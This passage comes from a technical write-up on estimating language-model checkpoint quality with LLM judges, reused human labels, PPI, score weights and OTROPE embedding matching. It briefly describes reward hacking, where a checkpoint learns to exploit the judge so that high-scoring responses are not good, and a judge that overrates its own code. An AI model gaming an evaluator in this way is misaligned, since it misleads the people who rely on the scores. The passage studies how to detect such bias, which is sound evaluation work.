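The ESS gives the exchange rate between old and new labels. If 2,000 old labels have an ESS of 3%, they are worth about 60 new ones. By the log-normal formula, that share corresponds to a KL of 1.75 nats, or 0.00175 nats per token for a 1,000-token response. If a rating costs $2, reusing the old set saves about $120. (As explained earlier, the ESS computed from the sample will probably look better than the true 3%.)

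In the example with padded answers, 60 new accept-or-reject ratings give a standard error of 0.063 and a wide interval of about ±0.12. Old labels without weights are less accurate still. They have a bias of 0.09, so even an unlimited number of them would have the same root-mean-square error as 30 new ratings.

The team also has to decide how many responses the judge should score for each one that people rate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* derives a square-root rule for its own estimator, and the same calculation works for PPI. If a rating costs $c_Y$ and a judged response costs $c_f$, the variance for a given budget is lowest when

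$$\frac{n}{N}=\frac{\sigma_{Y-f}}{\sigma_f}\sqrt{\frac{c_f}{c_Y}}.$$

In the example, the standard deviations are 0.49 for the residuals and 0.18 for the proxy scores. At $2 per rating and half a cent per judged response, the best ratio is about seven judged responses per rating, and beyond that the money is better spent on more ratings.

A team with several judges can chain them. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a cascade with a strong judge $f_1$ and a cheap judge $f_2$:

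$$\frac1n\sum\big(Y-\lambda f_1\big)+\frac1N\sum\big(\lambda f_1-\lambda' f_2\big)+\frac1M\sum\lambda' f_2.$$

People rate $n$ responses, the strong judge also scores $N$ others, and the cheap judge scores $M$ more. The full method solves an optimisation problem to choose which combinations of judges to use and how often. It relies mostly on cheap judges when the budget is small and adds expensive ones as the budget grows. This requires the covariances between the human ratings and the judges' scores, which can come from an existing labelled dataset because wrong covariances make the plan less efficient but don't bias the estimate.

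Choosing which responses to rate, as Gao and colleagues do, can give a more precise estimate for the same budget. Their rule selects each response with probability proportional to the standard deviation of the ratings that such a response would get. In the running example, this would reduce the noise from raters' disagreement by less than 2%, because raters are almost as divided about plain answers as about padded ones. The rule helps more when raters agree about most responses and disagree about a few.

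### The mean transport test

A few new labels can also show whether the old ones are still usable without weights. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends 50 to 200 ratings per policy. Recalibrating the judge on the old labels first makes the mean residual under $\pi_0$ zero. Raters then score a sample of the current checkpoint's responses, and a t-test checks whether the mean residual is still zero. This is a test for bias, because the bias of PPI with old labels is the old mean residual minus the new one.

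Besides the misleading policy described earlier, the test detected a judge that overrated its own code. The researchers calibrated GPT-4o-mini as a judge of code written by GPT-4o, using automatic tests instead of human raters. The mean residual was −0.065 on code that GPT-4o-mini had written itself and −0.28 on deliberately faulty code.

Smaller shifts are harder to detect. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of

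$$\Delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\frac{\sigma_{Y-f}}{\sqrt n}.$$

| New labels | Detectable shift, accept-or-reject ratings | Detectable shift, graded ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.015 |

The middle column uses the residual standard deviation of 0.49 from the running example, and the last column assumes 0.15. With accept-or-reject ratings, a shift of 0.065 would take about 450 labels.

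In the running example, recalibration subtracts 0.10 from every proxy score, leaving a mean residual of −0.09 under the current checkpoint. The test detects this residual only 25% of the time with 50 labels and 74% with 200. Allowing for the error in a recalibration based on 400 old labels lowers the 74% to 57%. A team that treated passing the test as permission to use the old labels would often report an improvement when quality had fallen.

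The test also misses errors that cancel out. Suppose the judge overrates padded answers by 0.3 and underrates plain ones by 0.2. If 40% of answers are padded and 60% are plain, the mean residual is zero and the test correctly passes. If the next checkpoint reverses those shares, the mean residual becomes −0.10. *Causal Judge Evaluation* suggests testing the residuals separately within ten bands of the judge's score, though each band then has only a tenth of the labels.

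A team that has collected 200 new ratings can add their mean residual to the proxy average whether the checkpoint passes or fails the test. This is ordinary PPI with new labels, and it is unbiased in both cases. *Causal Judge Evaluation* mentions this correction but by default does not report a level for a policy that fails, because the correction fixes only the mean. That caution seems unnecessary when the team wants only the mean. The test is more useful for flagging problems at checkpoints whose quality nobody plans to estimate precisely.

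### Weights on the judge's score

Much of the variation in a sequence ratio comes from wording that has nothing to do with quality. Averaging the ratio over all old responses with the same proxy score removes that variation. The average turns out to have a simple form. Let $p_0(s)$ and $p_\pi(s)$ be the shares of responses with score $s$ under the two checkpoints. Applying the earlier identity $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W\,h]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h]$ to any function $h$ of the score, and grouping both sides by score, gives

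$$\sum_s p_0(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W\mid f=s]\,h(s)=\sum_s p_\pi(s)\,h(s).$$

This holds for every $h$, so the coefficients must match:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W\mid f=s]=\frac{p_\pi(s)}{p_0(s)}.$$

If a score of 0.8 is twice as common among the current checkpoint's responses as among the old checkpoint's, each old label with that score has weight 2. The team can estimate both shares by counting responses, without token probabilities. The stabilised weights in *Causal Judge Evaluation* approximate the same ratio by smoothing the noisy sequence ratios instead.

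These weights never have a larger second moment than the sequence ratios, and output length doesn't affect them directly. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.15 and training raises their mean by 0.1, the second moment is $e^{(0.1/0.15)^2}=1.56$. 400 labels then have an ESS of about 256, even if the sequence ratios have collapsed.

*Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023) is a precedent. It averages the full ratio over all observations with the same outcome, which here is the human rating $Y$. That version needs no further assumption, because the rating is the quantity being averaged. But nobody has rated the new responses, so the team would have to estimate the weights by regressing the sequence ratios on the ratings, and collapsed ratios would make that regression unreliable. Using the judge's score avoids this problem but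 requires a further assumption.

The assumption is that responses with the same score have the same mean residual under both checkpoints. With $m_0(s)$ and $m_\pi(s)$ for those means, the bias is

$$\sum_s p_\pi(s)\,\big(m_0(s)-m_\pi(s)\big).$$

The running example satisfies the assumption because each kind of answer has its own score. The score weights are 0.5, 2 and 1, the same as the exact sequence weights, and the estimate is 0.52. Now suppose the judge gives 0.75 to both plain and padded answers. Training still turns half of the plain answers into padded ones, but the distribution of scores stays the same, so every score weight is 1 and the estimate is 0.58, the old checkpoint's quality. Exact sequence weights would still give 0.52.

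Reward hacking tends to break the assumption in this way. Most of the old checkpoint's responses with a score of 0.9 may have been good, but many responses with that score are not good when they come from a checkpoint that has learned to exploit the judge. The method still corrects their scores using residuals from the old checkpoint's responses.

The assumption can fail without any hacking, because a passing answer is less likely to be correct when overall accuracy is lower. In the earlier example, the judge passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of incorrect ones, and accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. Among the old answers, 90% of those that passed and 30% of those that failed were correct. The judge passes 60% of the new answers, so score weights give $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.3=0.66$. The true accuracy is 0.50 and unweighted PPI gave 0.60, so weighting made the estimate worse.

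That calculation also shows that, when the shares are estimated from the sample, the estimate is the average old rating at each score, averaged over the fresh responses' scores. This is the same as recalibrating the judge on the old labels and then scoring the fresh responses with it, an approach that did well in the benchmark described earlier.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested the effect of a changed success rate on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. People preferred the first answer in about 51% of the pairs. When that share was 30% in the calibration labels, the recalibrated estimate was 0.14 too low, and when it was 70%, the estimate was 0.14 too high. The method of Lee and colleagues, which assumes constant error rates, had an average bias below 0.007. When the shares matched, recalibration was more accurate, with an error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for the error-rate method.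 Recalibration is therefore better for checkpoints of similar quality, while the error-rate method is better when quality has really changed a lot and the error rates have stayed the same.

Adding other features to the score can weaken the assumption. If the judge gives similar scores to plain and padded answers, weighting by score and length together would separate them. But more features mean smaller groups and larger weights, and with enough features to identify each response, the weight is the sequence ratio again. Scores outside the range of the old labeled responses are also a problem, because there are no labels to compare them with. By default, *Causal Judge Evaluation* allows at most 5% of fresh responses to fall outside that range.

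### Matching responses by content

OTROPE, the method that Xiang and colleagues propose, uses a far richer description of each response than its score. An embedding model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute embeddings for the labelled old responses and the fresh ones.
2. Measure the distance from every old response to every fresh one.
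3. Choose non-negative weights $w_i$ for the old responses, adding up to 1, so that the weighted old set is as close as possible to the fresh set.
4. Add the weighted residuals $\sum_i w_i(Y_i-f_i)$ to the proxy average.

"Close" here means optimal transport distance, the lowest total cost of moving the probability in one set onto the other. With $\Gamma_{ij}$ for the amount moved between old response $i$ and fresh response $j$, and $d_{ij}$ for their distance, the problem is

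$$\min_{w,\,\Gamma\ge0}\;\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,d_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_i\Gamma_{ij}=\frac1N,\quad\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}=w_i.$$

Because the weights are unconstrained, each fresh response's whole share of the weight can go to the nearest old response. *Reweighting samples under covariate shift using a Wasserstein distance criterion* (Reygner and Touboul, 2020) uses this to express the best weights in terms of nearest neighbours. An old response that is the closest match for 30 of 1,000 fresh responses has weight 0.03. This is equivalent to giving every fresh response the residual of its nearest labelled neighbour. OTROPE uses a smoothed version, in which the residual for each fresh response comes from several neighbours.

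Without the exact ratio, the correction relies on smoothness. The residual must depend only on the embedding, and for some constant $L$, any two responses at distance $d$ must have residuals within $Ld$ of each other. The average error in the borrowed residuals is then at most $L$ times the average distance to the nearest neighbour. The old responses must also cover the region of embedding space where the new ones lie, which is easier than covering the same token sequences.

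Padding could easily violate smoothness. A plain answer and its padded version have almost the same meaning, so their embeddings may be close together, but their residuals differ by 0.3 in the running example. The method would then correct many padded answers with the residuals of plain ones.

The guaranteed rate of improvement is slow. Xiang and colleagues prove that the error is of order

$$N^{-1/2}+n^{-1/d_0}+N^{-1/d},$$

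where $d$ is the number of embedding dimensions and $d_0$ is roughly the number that the responses really occupy. They estimate $d_0$ at about 24 for Chatbot Arena and 29 for RewardBench 2. At 24, ten times as many labels reduce the middle term by only 9%. This is an upper limit, and the actual error may fall faster. The paper gives no confidence interval, and the usual one would be hard to justify for an estimator whose bias may shrink this slowly.

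### How well matching worked

The tests estimated how often people prefer one model's answers to those of a pool of opponents. For Chatbot Arena, the old labels were about 1,600 votes on answers by Koala-13B, a much weaker model than the two under evaluation. For RewardBench 2, they came from three open models. The proxy in this table is the majority vote of five small judges.

| Policy to evaluate | True win rate | Error of unweighted PPI | Error of classifier weights | Error of OTROPE |
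|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.755 | 0.124 | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.607 | 0.108 | 0.093 | 0.013 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.843 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.088 |
| Claude and human writers | 0.870 | 0.097 | 0.123 | 0.066 |

The first two rows are from Chatbot Arena and the others from RewardBench 2. With a trained combination of the judges instead of a majority vote, OTROPE's errors were 0.049, 0.010, 0.103 and 0.071, again the lowest in every case. (The combination was fitted to the same labels that supplied the residuals, so the majority vote is the cleaner test.)

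The classifier weights come from the paper's doubly robust baseline. Token probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell old responses from new ones and used its odds to estimate the ratios. The comparison therefore does not test exact ratios. Between models as different as Koala and GPT-4, exact ratios would almost certainly have put nearly all the weight on a few responses. Between neighbouring checkpoints they might well beat matching, but nobody has run that comparison.

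OTROPE beat exact ratios in the simulation described earlier. Its errors at shifts of 1 to 4 were 0.2, 1.0, 2.9 and 4.6, at most about half those of unweighted PPI. But the embedding in that simulation had only two numbers, and one of them was the feature that determined quality. A general-purpose text embedding is unlikely to isolate quality as well.

On real text, the results depend heavily on the embedding. Every row below uses the majority vote as its proxy, so the rows differ only in their weights.

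| Weights | Error for GPT-4 | Error for GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None (unweighted PPI) | 0.124 | 0.108 |
| Embedding reduced to 128 dimensions | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| Embedding reduced to 64 dimensions | 0.088 | 0.106 |
| Word counts instead of an embedding | 0.114 | 0.007 |

OTROPE still beats unweighted PPI each time, which Xiang and colleagues read as evidence of robustness. But halving the dimensions removes nearly all of the advantage for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and using word counts removes most of it for GPT-4. In practice, a team wouldn't know the true win rate, so it couldn't tell which version to trust.

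The results on RewardBench 2 were also unstable. The error for Claude had a standard deviation of 0.083 across ten repetitions, even though each repetition used the same fresh responses and drew 1,400 labels from a pool of 1,408. Coverage was also poor, with fresh responses nearly six times as far from the nearest old response as from each other. In Chatbot Arena the two distances were about equal, which suggests better coverage, but both could still be large. With 800 labels instead of 1,600, the error for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.013 to 0.083, compared with 0.113 for unweighted PPI.

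### Choosing between them

| Method | Extra cost | What it assumes | Effect of longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence weights | Scoring each label with both checkpoints | Exact probabilities and enough overlap | Useful labels fall roughly exponentially |
| New labels | Human ratings at each checkpoint | A random sample of responses | None, though raters need more time |
| Score weights | None | Same mean residual at each score | None directly |
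| Matching | Embeddings and up to five minutes on one GPU | Similar embeddings have similar residuals | One embedding has to summarise more text |

Length matters most for the sequence weights. For long outputs, only new labels avoid both collapsed weights and an assumption about the judge.

The old labels can still enter a mixture denominator, as described earlier, and they can also be used to recalibrate the proxy while new labels supply the correction. An error in the recalibrated proxy then can't bias the estimate, because the residuals on the new labels measure it.

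In the pass-or-fail example, the judge recalibrated on old labels gives an average of 0.66. The residuals on new labels average −0.16, which brings the estimate back to 0.50. The residual variance is 0.156, compared with 0.19 for the original judge and 0.25 for ratings alone. The old labels were badly misleading by themselves, but recalibrating on them reduces the number of new labels needed by about 18% compared with using the original judge.
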